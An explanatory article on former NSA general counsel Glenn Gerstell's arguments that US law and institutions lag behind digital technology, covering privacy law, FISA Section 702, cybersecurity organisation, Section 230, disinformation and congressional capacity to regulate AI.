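# Glenn Gerstell on whether the US government can govern AI and other new technology

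## Gerstell's career and his first warnings at the NSA

Glenn S. Gerstell is an American lawyer who was general counsel, or chief lawyer, of the National Security Agency (NSA) from 2015 to 2020. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. In speeches, essays and testimony since 2017, Gerstell has argued that digital technology changes faster than American government can make rules for it. He calls this change the digital revolution, or the fourth industrial revolution, by which he means the combined effect on society of the internet, connected devices, artificial intelligence (AI) and related technology. He first focused on cybersecurity and privacy, and later turned to the regulation of AI.

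### From telecommunications law to the NSA

Gerstell spent most of his career in private practice. *Glenn S. Gerstell*, his biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, records almost 40 years at the international law firm Milbank, where he focused on the telecommunications industry. He also sat on the President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which, according to The Cipher Brief's *Glenn Gerstell*, reports to the president and the Secretary of Homeland Security on threats to the nation's infrastructure. He therefore came to the NSA knowing a good deal about communications networks but rather little about intelligence. He told the legal magazine Lawdragon in 2016 that when a friend at the Pentagon suggested he apply, he thought the friend had dialled the wrong number.

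He held the post under Presidents Obama and Trump and left on 31 January 2020. He has since been a non-resident senior adviser at CSIS, a consultant and a company director, according to the National Press Club's *Glenn Gerstell, Former NSA General Counsel*.

The NSA's general counsel advises the agency's director, manages its lawyers and works out legal questions with the White House, Congress and other departments. The general counsel also makes sure that the agency's activities comply with the Constitution and other American law, according to Columbia Law School's *A Transparent Top Secret Organization?*, an account of a talk Gerstell gave there. Gerstell told Lawdragon that roughly 100 lawyers worked under him in six offices, which covered intelligence, cybersecurity, legislation, litigation, acquisition, and administrative and ethics law. In a 2020 interview, ACC Docket's *What Does it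 Take to Lead NSA's Legal Team?*, he gave the number as 55 when he started and over 100 when he left. Either most of the growth came in his first year or he was counting differently.

The NSA breaks into foreign systems and defends American ones, so its lawyers encounter new techniques early and must work out how older statutes apply to them. One such statute is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978. Gerstell's post also gave him a stake in whether the law changed, since some of the laws he described as outdated restrain the NSA. He knew how this looked, and told audiences several times that he was not asking for wider surveillance powers.

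### Who governs technology in Washington

Congress writes the statutes, and it works through committees whose subjects overlap. On 17 September 2025 a subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology held a hearing on the future of AI, House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The next day a subcommittee on courts and intellectual property held another, House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). In the Senate, Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, addressed a telecommunications subcommittee on AI and communications networks that July. Holding many hearings does not prove that Congress is stuck, but a bill that crosses several jurisdictions may need several committee chairs to agree. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, counted more than 300 AI-related bills introduced in Congress by February 2026, which he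 compares with some 1,200 in the state legislatures (Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*).

Agencies apply the statutes, usually by writing more detailed rules and enforcing them. They also divide the work by subject. In a 2017 speech at Duke University, *Confronting the Cybersecurity Challenge* (NSA, 2017), Gerstell counted at least six federal centres for cybersecurity. He told ACC Docket that the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the NSA may each have a different view of the national interest, and that his lawyers spent much of their time negotiating a common position. A new AI statute would also depend on these agencies. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*, Hundt (2026), another former chairman of the communications commission, thinks it nearly certain that Congress will pass a law on AI laboratories, and warns that recent Supreme Court rulings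 threaten the bipartisan agencies needed to carry it out.

Presidents can move faster because an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, needs no vote in Congress, though a later president can revoke it. Presidents also decide who handles a subject. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that in October 2026 the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, putting him in charge of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. Gerstell saw early how few steps an idea may need to reach the president. A few months into his job, he made an observation on a conference call with White House staff, and it ended up in a document that the president signed.

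People disagree about whether the executive should settle the largest questions this way. The lawyer Alan Raul argues that society's response to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is a "major question" that the Constitution reserves for Congress. Society for the Rule of Law's *Alan Raul in Tech Policy Press on AI Regulation* (2026) reproduces the passage.

Gerstell began his argument about privacy with the courts, which interpret statutes and the Constitution when someone brings a dispute.

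### The 2018 speech on privacy

Gerstell (2018) opened *Keynote Address by Glenn S. Gerstell, General Counsel NSA*, his speech to the American Bar Association's national security law conference on 1 November, by describing a 1998 Senate hearing. Hackers had told the senators that the country's computers, networks and software were dangerously insecure. Gerstell said this was the first congressional hearing on cybersecurity, and that the nation then took decades to appreciate the threat. He believed the country was now passing a similar turning point without noticing, and he discussed one consequence, the loss of any settled idea of privacy. Americans had kept adopting new technology, he said, without ever confronting what privacy means in a digital age.

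He contrasted this with cars and electricity. Regulation lagged behind those inventions too, but law and custom caught up before the technology got too far ahead. Kahn (2018), in *NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell Remarks to Georgetown Cybersecurity Law Institute*, printed a fuller version of the comparison, which Gerstell had given in May. By the time most families could afford a car, he said, governments had begun to set rules for driving, building and inspecting cars, and society had sorted out electricity and radio "over a few decades". The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Gerstell himself dated the internet's take-off to the 1990s, so in 2018 a few decades had barely passed. The contrast holds only if digital technology spread faster and reached deeper into life than its predecessors. Gerstell suggested this to both audiences in a rhetorical question, supported by little more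 than a forecast of 20 billion connected devices.

The legal examples are stronger. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but does not contain the word "privacy". In *Olmstead v. United States* in 1928, the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone was not a search, because the agents had only listened. The Court abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* in 1967, and a concurring opinion introduced the test of whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". During the 1970s, the Court decided that people have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to others, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, it held that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days or more of records showing where a mobile phone has been, because the owner can avoid creating those records only by disconnecting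 the phone.

Gerstell objected to the courts' method. American courts give no advisory opinions and rule only on the case, and the technology, before them, so they look backwards. He thought this worked well enough for negligence, where later judges can apply the principle from a ruling about a railway platform injury to quite different accidents, but badly where the principle itself referred to a particular device. In May, while *Carpenter* was still pending, he had predicted that even a brilliant opinion would rest entirely on the phones of the day. The Court described its eventual decision as narrow, and the nine justices produced five opinions. Gerstell took this split as a sign that even the best legal minds disagreed about the right approach in a case he considered fairly straightforward.

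Gerstell's clearest example of how a forward-looking statute can become outdated was the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to update privacy law for computers. Under the act, investigators need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain the contents of a message stored for less than 180 days. For an older message, they need only a court order based on its relevance to an investigation. Congress drew this line because most email systems at the time kept nothing for longer than six months, so a message that survived looked more like an ordinary business record. Storage then became cheap and almost limitless, and people began to keep their most sensitive correspondence for years, so the act gave that correspondence the weaker protection.

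The speech's footnotes qualify this point slightly. After an appeals court ruling in 2010, the Justice Department began using warrants for email in all criminal cases, and it made this official policy in 2013. Congress had not fixed the problem in the statute, however, so a later department could drop the policy. Congress did amend the act in 2018, through the CLOUD Act, to deal with investigators' access to communications stored abroad. Gerstell thought such "one-off, hand-crafted solutions" took too much time and labour to keep up with the technology.

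He made a similar complaint about FISA. The 1978 act set up a court-approved process for electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, and it rests on a four-part definition of "electronic surveillance" that has hardly changed. The government's powers under the act depend partly on the type of collection and where it happens. The act has no specific provision for ubiquitous encryption, web-based applications or servers scattered around the world. Gerstell gave Congress credit for Section 702, a 2008 addition that lets the government compel American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners overseas, but he described it as the answer to a single technological problem.

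Later events complicate his diagnosis of Section 702. In April 2026 Gerstell (2026), in *FISA Section 702 Isn't Broken*, urged Congress to renew the temporary provision unchanged. He argued that restrictions adopted in 2024 were working, since FBI searches of the collected material for information about Americans had fallen from 119,000 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress had also created a commission to study the reforms, and the House minority leader had appointed Gerstell to it, but two years later other appointments were overdue and the commission still needed money to start. Congress failed to agree on renewal, and the authority expired on 12 June, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the lapse to inaction in Congress.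 Surveillance did not stop that day, because the collection could continue until the court's current annual authorisation ran out, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

An idle commission and a missed deadline fit Gerstell's picture of a slow government, but the reasons for the deadlock fit it less well, because legislators did not need to understand a new technology better to resolve it. By his own account, they disagreed about whether the FBI should need a warrant, and some Democrats did not trust the administration with the power.

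The last gap he described in 2018 is between how the law treats government and how it treats business. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies, and federal privacy statutes cover only certain kinds of data, such as financial and health records. The law may therefore forbid the government to intercept information that a company can use or sell almost freely. Europe had just introduced the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers firms anywhere in the world that hold personal data on people in the EU, and California had passed a consumer privacy law. Gerstell warned that if Washington did nothing, American companies would end up following rules written by others. One consequence of the gap came up again in 2026, when critics of Section 702 tried to use its renewal to stop federal agencies from buying Americans' data from commercial brokers. Gerstell wanted Congress to consider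 that question separately.

### What he asked for

Gerstell asked lawmakers to stop addressing privacy one problem at a time. He named three options, which were comprehensive new rules on personal data, an update of the existing laws, and voluntary industry standards, but he declined to choose between them. As a serving official he had little choice, but the speech is therefore much more specific about the problem than about the solution. In May he had gone slightly further, asking whether regulators should review the privacy and security of connected products before they are sold, as they review the safety of new drugs.

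He asked more of lawyers, who he said should lead the public discussion and stop reflexively dismissing proposals as anti-privacy or anti-security, especially in arguments about encryption. He suggested they might begin by reconsidering the 1967 test. Under what he called a functional approach, a court would look less at how or where information was collected and mainly at what kind of information it is: how intimate it is, how its owner protects it, and whether the owner truly chose to share it. Such a test might protect medical records more strictly than the time, duration and parties of a phone call.

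Civil libertarians will notice that last example, because Congress had reformed the surveillance of phone records shortly before Gerstell joined the NSA. Applying the proposal to those records would not obviously have taken any constitutional protection from Americans, though, since the Court had already held in 1979 that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. More oddly, the proposal comes close to *Carpenter*, in which the majority relied on how much the location records revealed and on the fact that phone users had not really volunteered them. If judges can already reason this way, case law may adapt to new technology better than Gerstell allowed.

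### From privacy to AI

None of this was about AI. The examples in the 2018 speech are telephones, bank records, email and servers. In January 2020, shortly before he left the agency, Gerstell named AI, 5G networks and connected devices among the technologies widening the threat in cyberspace, and C4ISRNET reported his view that the intelligence agencies needed to hire AI experts. But the remedies he proposed that day were for cybersecurity and surveillance. He wanted more central direction of the government's work and laws to replace what he called a "four-decade-old system". People concerned with AI policy had come across him by then. The files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, some of which EPIC (2020) obtained and published, include a copy of his 2019 New York Times essay.

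Several years before he commented publicly on how to regulate AI, and before the recent alarm about AI models, Gerstell already thought that law lags behind technology and that Congress is too slow to fix it. But he based this view on surveillance and data protection law, where the statutes were decades old, and AI had no old federal statute to replace. The 180-day rule is the part of his argument that applies most easily to AI. Wheeler similarly observed of AI bills in 2026 that legislators tend to define the future by what they know today.

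Gerstell's main texts are these:

- **February 2017:** a speech at Duke, in which he favoured a single lead agency for cybersecurity.
- **April 2018:** a speech, NSA's *How We Need to Prepare for a Global Cyber Pandemic* (2018), in which he asked whether markets alone should set the pace at which people adopt connected technology.
- **May 2018:** the Georgetown speech, with the first version of his argument about privacy law.
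- **November 2018:** the speech to the American Bar Association's conference.
- **September 2019:** "I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution", his essay in the New York Times.
- **January 2020:** farewell remarks on the gap between cyber threats and the government's response.
- **2020:** an essay in the New Yorker on the institutions he would change.
- **April 2021:** testimony to Congress on technology and information warfare.
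- **2023:** public remarks on regulating AI.
- **February 2024:** an article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, against a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches.
- **April 2026:** a second Lawfare article on Section 702, in which he asked Congress to renew it as it stood.

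## Why he thinks government falls behind

In 2018, Gerstell complained mostly about statutes and courts. His New York Times essay the following year, *I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution* (Gerstell, 2019), gave a wider explanation that included money, staff and political will. Landau (2019), in *The NSA General Counsel's Proposal for a Moonshot*, found the essay almost philosophical for an intelligence agency's lawyer. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told fellow commissioners that a lot of Gerstell's essay applied to them.

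Gerstell argues that technology leaves less time to respond to threats, so government has to prepare in advance. Preparation takes money and experts, and he thinks nothing compels politicians to provide either until something goes wrong. He added in 2021 that much of the work now falls to private companies, which Washington has been reluctant to regulate.

### Less time to respond

A centre below the NSA's operations centre watches for missile launches. Gerstell wrote that if North Korea fired a ballistic missile at Los Angeles, the people on watch might have half an hour or more, in theory enough time to alert the military to shoot it down. They would detect a cyberattack on the power grid only as it happened. They might see a hypersonic cruise missile seconds or minutes before it struck, and he said the country had no way of stopping one.

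This comparison is about military operations, and a faster Congress would not give the watch officer more time. It bears on lawmaking only indirectly. If nobody can warn of an attack, the defences must already be paid for and in place. Gerstell seems to have had this in mind, since he expected improvement, perhaps a decade later, to come less from deterrence than from more resilient systems.

He also thought that society had less time to make rules. Railways, electricity and cars each took several decades to become ubiquitous, whereas Americans were already arguing about how to regulate Facebook a dozen years after it became popular. In 2018 he had praised lawmakers for catching up with cars by the time most families could afford one. Now he pointed out that serious safety features became mandatory only in the late 1960s, about seventy years after the first useful cars appeared in the late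 19th century, so lawmakers were not quick in the past. This argument is better than the 2018 version because it requires only that technology now spreads faster, not that law has become slower.

Some of the delay comes from the law. In an April 2021 Politico article, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), Gerstell described a "sharp delineation" between the agencies that watch foreign cyber activity and those that watch domestic activity. In Zero Day's *Mind the Gap*, he explained that once foreign traffic reaches American networks, the NSA must hand the matter to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, and that the FBI cannot get a search warrant fast enough to follow the traffic. Foreign hackers know this and work from American servers.

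General Paul Nakasone, who then ran the NSA, agreed that adversaries exploit the time a warrant takes, but he told senators that his agency was not asking for new powers, according to The Washington Times. The delay comes from a constitutional protection, and Gerstell acknowledged that Congress and the courts had divided the work this way to protect civil liberties. He also complained about the number of agencies involved. In C4ISRNET's *Here are the NSA general counsel’s cybersecurity warnings* (2020), he said that American laws and government structures "are not where they need to be", though he conceded that officials had done much important work.

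### Money without a crisis

Gerstell expected the security agencies to need new systems to capture, store and analyse the data from connected devices, and new expertise in AI and quantum computing. He thought all this would be a far bigger effort than putting a man on the moon. The country was spending roughly $60 billion a year on intelligence, and he said that might have to rise significantly. Western democracies were already straining to pay for decaying infrastructure, ageing populations and better-equipped armed forces. He did not say how large the increase should be, so it is difficult to tell underinvestment from ordinary thrift. He also warned that money would not be enough unless the agencies changed how they worked.

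Gerstell thought the government would not invest enough because the digital revolution is a trend with no forcing event, meaning a crisis that compels a government to act on a problem it has put off. The intelligence agencies reorganised themselves relatively quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because that threat was immediate and specific. He predicted that the country would see how little it had invested only after a crisis. A government can repair decayed roads later, but he doubted that it could catch up in the same way with a fast-moving technology. Gerstell (2021), in *Statement of Glenn S. Gerstell*, applied the same idea to disinformation, by which he meant knowingly false or baseless information spread to mislead. He told a House armed services subcommittee that because disinformation corrodes institutions gradually, "there's no one day that we must fix the problem".

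If this is right, a crisis or a deadline should produce action, but often neither does. In 2018 Congress held widely watched hearings on how social media companies had harvested data and how foreigners had used their platforms to interfere in elections. It then passed neither a privacy law nor new rules for platforms, as Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). Congress also creates forcing events for itself by writing expiry dates into statutes, yet it let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Gerstell may still be right that governments neglect slow trends, although he gave no examples and said only that history suggests it. But a forcing event does not seem to be enough when legislators disagree about what to do.

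### Who would do the work

Gerstell thought that people might be harder to find than money. Many of the intelligence community's experts on Russian and Chinese forces had joined during the Reagan administration, he wrote in the 2019 essay, and others had built up their technical skills after 2001. Many of both groups were close to retirement or had left for private companies. Younger engineers, meanwhile, believed they could change the world from a technology company, so public service was no longer almost the only work that offered a sense of mission. A few months later, C4ISRNET reported, he listed the specialists the agencies needed to understand China's rise, including experts in metallurgy, crop genetics and port logistics as well as AI.

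The shortage has continued, but not only for the reasons he gave. Medill on the Hill's *Congress aims for more active cybersecurity policy* (2026) quoted a complaint that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organisation for operations in cyberspace, had both cut personnel over the previous year. An opinion article in CyberScoop described graduates who had agreed to several years of government service in exchange for government-funded cybersecurity training, then ran into hiring freezes and bureaucratic barriers. The government had recruited these graduates and then failed to employ them, a problem it could fix without outbidding Silicon Valley.

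In the 2021 testimony, Gerstell argued that responsibility for national security had partly moved to the private sector. Companies hold vast stores of personal data, run the platforms where people get their news and operate the computers that other businesses depend on. Amazon and Microsoft had almost half of the country's cloud computing capacity. He said a problem at General Motors in its heyday would not have affected national wellbeing, whereas a mishap at Google might disrupt society. This understates the importance of General Motors, which Washington rescued in 2009 because it feared the collapse would damage the economy, though a carmaker's failure would unfold more slowly than one at Google.

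AI has strengthened this part of his case. In 2019 he observed that the most sophisticated algorithms no longer came from the Pentagon or the NSA but from universities and companies. By May 2026 the NSA had installed a model from the AI company Anthropic in its classified networks while the Pentagon was removing the same company's model from its computers, according to *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026).

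Gerstell gave two political reasons why the government had not done more about these companies. Americans had historically taken "a minimal and reactive approach" to regulating business, and disinformation had "itself become a paralyzing political issue". He also mentioned Americans' discomfort with regulating speech and the lack of any obvious remedy. His remark about paralysis was only about disinformation, and it does not easily apply to AI. Kornberg and Kinsella gave AI regulation as an example of an issue on which the parties had not yet taken opposing sides, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat jointly released a draft law on frontier models.

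His larger worry was that the internet would erode the trust a government needs to raise money or make rules, so that the digital revolution would weaken the institutions that had to respond to it. He told the subcommittee that confidence in the military had fallen from 70% in 2018 to 56%, and that trust in Congress, the presidency and the news media was below half. He said there was no way of knowing how much of this came from disinformation, and appealed to common sense. This is probably the weakest part of his diagnosis, because the evidence is thin and falling trust has other plausible explanations.

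### What Congress knows

Gerstell criticizes Congress most directly over old laws and political showmanship. Neither the 2019 essay nor the 2021 testimony blames its committees or its lack of technical staff. In *A TikTok ban won’t solve our problems*, Gerstell (2023) noted that Congress had come "tantalizingly close" to a basic data privacy law in 2022, after years of debate, but had still not passed one. President Trump had tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app under a 1977 statute, but TikTok persuaded a court that the statute did not cover it. Gerstell thought politicians had adopted partial bans mostly to sound tough on China. He feared that "political winds" would push the country into something bold that it had not thought through.

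Congress did later pass a law against TikTok, but carrying it out evidently depended on private companies, much as Gerstell had told the House in 2021. In a January 2025 CNBC report listed by CSIS, he said that it was up to Apple and Google whether to keep the app in their stores. Four days later, a Washington Post headline described TikTok as "banned but still alive".

Other people, including some members of Congress, have made the stronger claim that Congress cannot keep up because it does not understand technology. Senator Peter Welch told a 2023 hearing on AI that he had concluded it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology" (Boise State Public Radio, 2023). Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, has worried that AI will outpace lawmakers, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The way Congress divides its work also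 makes it harder to keep up. Approximately eighty committees and subcommittees claim some part of cybersecurity, according to Handler (2020) in *The 5×5*.

The fullest evidence comes from Kornberg and Kinsella's report for the Brennan Center for Justice, though some of its figures were already old in 2023. In a 2016 survey, 81% of senior congressional staff rated it very important to have good policy experts who favoured neither party, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lost nearly 35% of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members on policy, lost more than 27%. The staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016.

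Kornberg and Kinsella also tried to show that ignorance costs money. From 2005 to 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors that Boeing was building along the border. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but nobody seems to have raised them in congressional oversight, and Boeing assured legislators that the technology was proven. The government cancelled the project in 2011. The case shows what can happen when legislators have to rely on the seller, though one failed project does not prove much about Congress in general, and officials in the executive branch had missed or tolerated the same problems.

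Congress also relies on the companies that sell AI to explain it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reported in June 2026 that many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that Congress might regulate, and that company briefings supply the knowledge Congress lacks. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, said that aides come to him with only the instruction that their boss wants to do something on AI.

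Congress once had an office for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the OTA produced some 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. During the debates over the Clean Air Act, its staff helped two committees work out the consequences of different provisions. When Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer.

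Many reformers want the office back, but Betsy Wright Hawkings wrote in Cato Unbound's *Congressional Tech Knowledge Must Start at Home* (2019) that people had "overly romanticized" its effect. She was a chief of staff for most of her 25 years in Congress, seven of which came before the office closed. She allowed that it might have been a resource to some committees and certainly was one to academics. Her account is compatible with the Clean Air Act story, because the office sent full reports to the committees that had asked for them and only summaries to everyone else. A few committees could have found it invaluable while most offices barely noticed it.

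Congress has since rebuilt some of what it lost. A science and technology team at the GAO grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 by August 2023. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. He added that Congress can fund such bodies as generously as it likes but does not seem to want to. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

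Congress's lack of expertise is partly its own choice. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, told Harvard's Ash Center that Congress cut its own staff in response to political incentives and moved many of those who remained from policy to communications and constituents' problems. He considers a revived office necessary but not sufficient. Laura Manley, in testimony to the House science committee, called the usual story of too few experts and a slow Congress correct on its face, but said it left out what makes members want expertise. Gerstell similarly wrote in 2019 that political will mattered more than resources.

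### A referee, or fewer rules

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, would move the technical decisions out of Congress. He agrees that legislating on technology "doesn't come naturally" to Congress, and notes that members have debated how to protect children online since the late 1990s. But he also doubts that ordinary regulation would work, because developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do.

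His bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk and decide which frontier models meet them. A company whose model qualified would not be liable under state law for that category. As companies competed and practices improved, the centre would raise its requirements without Congress having to pass a new law each time.

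This addresses the problem with the 1986 email statute, in which Congress fixed a technical assumption that soon became wrong. It does less about the other problems, because Congress would still have to pass the bill and the centre would need the experts whom Gerstell feared government could not attract. An industry's best practice may also be poor, and a company that met it would still be safe from state lawsuits. Liccardo himself says that model testing has limited reliability, yet the centre would depend on some such judgement to decide which companies had earned the protection. He wants safeguards against political influence over the centre, with the current administration particularly in mind.

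A more basic objection is that slowness may be useful. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in 2025 that holding back new rules protects innovation. Gerstell tends to treat every gap between law and technology as a failure, but his best example partly supports Thierer, because Congress might have written a better email statute if it had waited ten years.

But restraint towards companies does not give agencies the money and engineers they lack, or remove outdated rules such as the 180-day rule for email.

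## The institutions and laws he would change

Gerstell made his proposals between 2017 and 2021, first for cybersecurity and then for disinformation. He developed some in detail, using another country's approach as a model and listing drawbacks, but gave others only a single sentence.

### One agency for cybersecurity

Gerstell made his most detailed proposal in the 2017 speech at Duke, which the NSA published. He wanted a new lead department or agency to take over the government's scattered cybersecurity work. At the time, the NSA protected classified and military networks and could approve the equipment used on them. The Department of Homeland Security mostly advised the civilian agencies, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote their standards. Nobody had any real authority to regulate or defend the networks of private companies. During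 an attack, nobody could act without formal requests, several layers of approval and a funding decision. Gerstell compared this to a fire department that needs the mayor's approval and cash from the city treasury before it can send a truck.

His model was Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had just replaced four separate bodies. It sits inside GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, because GCHQ already had the experts and the intelligence. British officials knew that the public might distrust this arrangement after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the two agencies' surveillance in 2013. They promised to publish data on threats in response, and left most of the centre's building unsecured so that outside specialists could teach the staff there.

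Gerstell called the case for a unified agency "fairly compelling" but admitted that it had drawbacks. Each department understands its own systems best, and the Department of Homeland Security's troubles had shown how hard it is to start a new organisation. The unified agency would set and enforce standards on federal networks, and might even shut a network down. It would need a single budget, and Congress would have to give fewer committees a say.

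Gerstell left open where to put it, mentioning a new cabinet department, Homeland Security and the NSA itself, which he thought "certainly worth exploring". Wherever it went, it would need the NSA's warnings about foreign hackers. He conceded that confronting the threat might unavoidably involve more monitoring of communications.

In the 2019 essay, Gerstell wrote that private companies would have to do more to defend themselves, with active help from the national security agencies. The government could not protect every business from every attack, and the law generally forbids businesses to hack back. Companies wanted classified warnings and the agencies wanted details of break-ins, but both had good reasons for secrecy.

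He suggested that companies might have a duty to report cyber incidents and share some data and technology with the government. He also raised the idea of national service for technical experts, but said he was not advocating any of these measures. By now he was more cautious about the British centre, and asked only whether American businesses and politicians would accept anything like it.

### A civilian alternative

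Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, replied that Americans had already debated this and decided against it. In 1965 the government made a civilian agency, now called NIST, responsible for computer security outside the national security agencies. Most countries gave that job to a security agency. Congress confirmed the American choice in the Computer Security Act of 1987, over the NSA's objections.

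Companies around the world use NIST's encryption standards and security guidelines. Landau thinks they trust NIST because it does not regulate them and, above all, because it is not an intelligence agency. After Snowden's disclosures, she expected that NSA involvement in American products would hurt sales abroad. She thinks NIST's real problem is that its budget is too small for its task.

Landau also objected to Gerstell's view that companies should retain more data and make it available to the government, with safeguards, for national security purposes. She cited Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had questioned whether people should lose their privacy rights in information merely because they share it with a company. On that view, the growth of private databases is a reason to restrict the government's access further.

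Landau took Gerstell to mean that the intelligence community should run cybersecurity for the civilian economy, which is more than he had said. Her reply is a good argument against putting the lead agency inside the NSA, but a weaker one against the rest of his case. NIST writes standards, but it does not track foreign hackers or respond to break-ins, and a larger budget would not shorten the chain of approvals Gerstell complained about. Congress could not simply make NIST the lead agency either, because NIST would lose some of the trust that Landau values if it had the power to enforce rules. She agreed that no company can hold off a determined foreign state alone, so somebody with access to intelligence has to warn it. A civilian lead agency that works closely with the NSA would meet most of her objections.

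Congress has made some changes in this direction. In 2018 it turned a Homeland Security directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and at the start of 2021 it created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House. It added both to the existing bodies without replacing any. In 2022 it also passed a law adopting the reporting duty for companies that run critical infrastructure.

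In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, one of the six centres Gerstell had counted at Duke. Her office's *Fact Sheet* described it as redundant and noted that numerous other bodies coordinate cyber issues. Gerstell had made much the same complaint, but Gabbard cut back one of these bodies without putting another in charge.

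### Section 230

In November 2020 Gerstell discussed disinformation in the New Yorker and asked Congress to amend Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Facebook, whereas a newspaper can be sued for printing a libellous letter. The section also protects services when they remove posts. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, credits it with making social media, review sites and knowledge-sharing sites possible.

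Gerstell thought the section had come to protect a harmful business model. In the 2021 testimony, he described platforms that depend on advertising and use secret algorithms to spread material whether or not it is accurate. According to The Washington Times (2020), he wanted to impose some liability on platforms in a way that "neither cripples them nor allows them to remain unaccountable". That wording does not specify which posts a company would be liable for. Five months later, he told Congress only that "some amendment" could be helpful.

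Liability is also a poor fit for most disinformation. A false claim that masks are useless does not libel anyone, so even without Section 230, usually nobody would have grounds to sue. Scientific American also warned that a proposed duty to remove illegal content promptly would favour Facebook, which can afford many moderators and lawyers, while smaller sites would remove too much to avoid liability. Many Republicans wanted to change Section 230 because they thought platforms were censoring conservatives, whereas Gerstell wanted platforms to do more about falsehoods.

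Since then judges have changed Section 230 more than Congress has. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the section gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. In *Section 230*, their collected posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon call this a huge change because the section's main value was in ending bad cases as early as possible. A company may now have to fight a long case that it would once have escaped quickly.

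In 2018 Gerstell doubted that courts could keep up with technology, yet in this case they acted while Congress was still debating. The courts were not trying to reduce disinformation, however, and the ruling does not distinguish between true and false posts. Congress has recently concentrated on children. The House passed an online safety bill in June 2026, but the Senate had a competing measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in mid-November senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill.

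### Lies about elections

Gerstell also proposed, in the New Yorker, making "knowing falsehoods" illegal, and said this would not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In his testimony, he gave the much narrower example of deliberately spreading incorrect information about polling places, which he compared to filing a false police report.

The narrower version is much easier to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. But in a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, it said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

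Gerstell admitted that malicious lies can be hard to tell from pranks, but he argued that the distinction is still worth making. This is convincing for lies about polling places, because anyone can check where and when people vote, and courts decide questions of intent all the time. But a law against such lies would do little about the disinformation that worried him most, because it would not cover claims that an election was stolen or that a vaccine is dangerous. Bills to make lies about voting procedures a federal crime have repeatedly failed in Congress since 2007.

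### A national disinformation center

Gerstell told Congress in 2021 that the government could organise itself better by setting up a national disinformation center inside the intelligence community, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center created after the September 11 attacks. The center would address his complaint that different agencies watch foreign and domestic activity. He imagined Russia or Iran spreading false information during a hurricane about the storm's path or the escape routes, with enough apparent confirmation that people might take weeks to accept the truth. But he described the center in only one sentence, and did not mention its powers, its budget or what it would do about Americans who repeat foreign lies.

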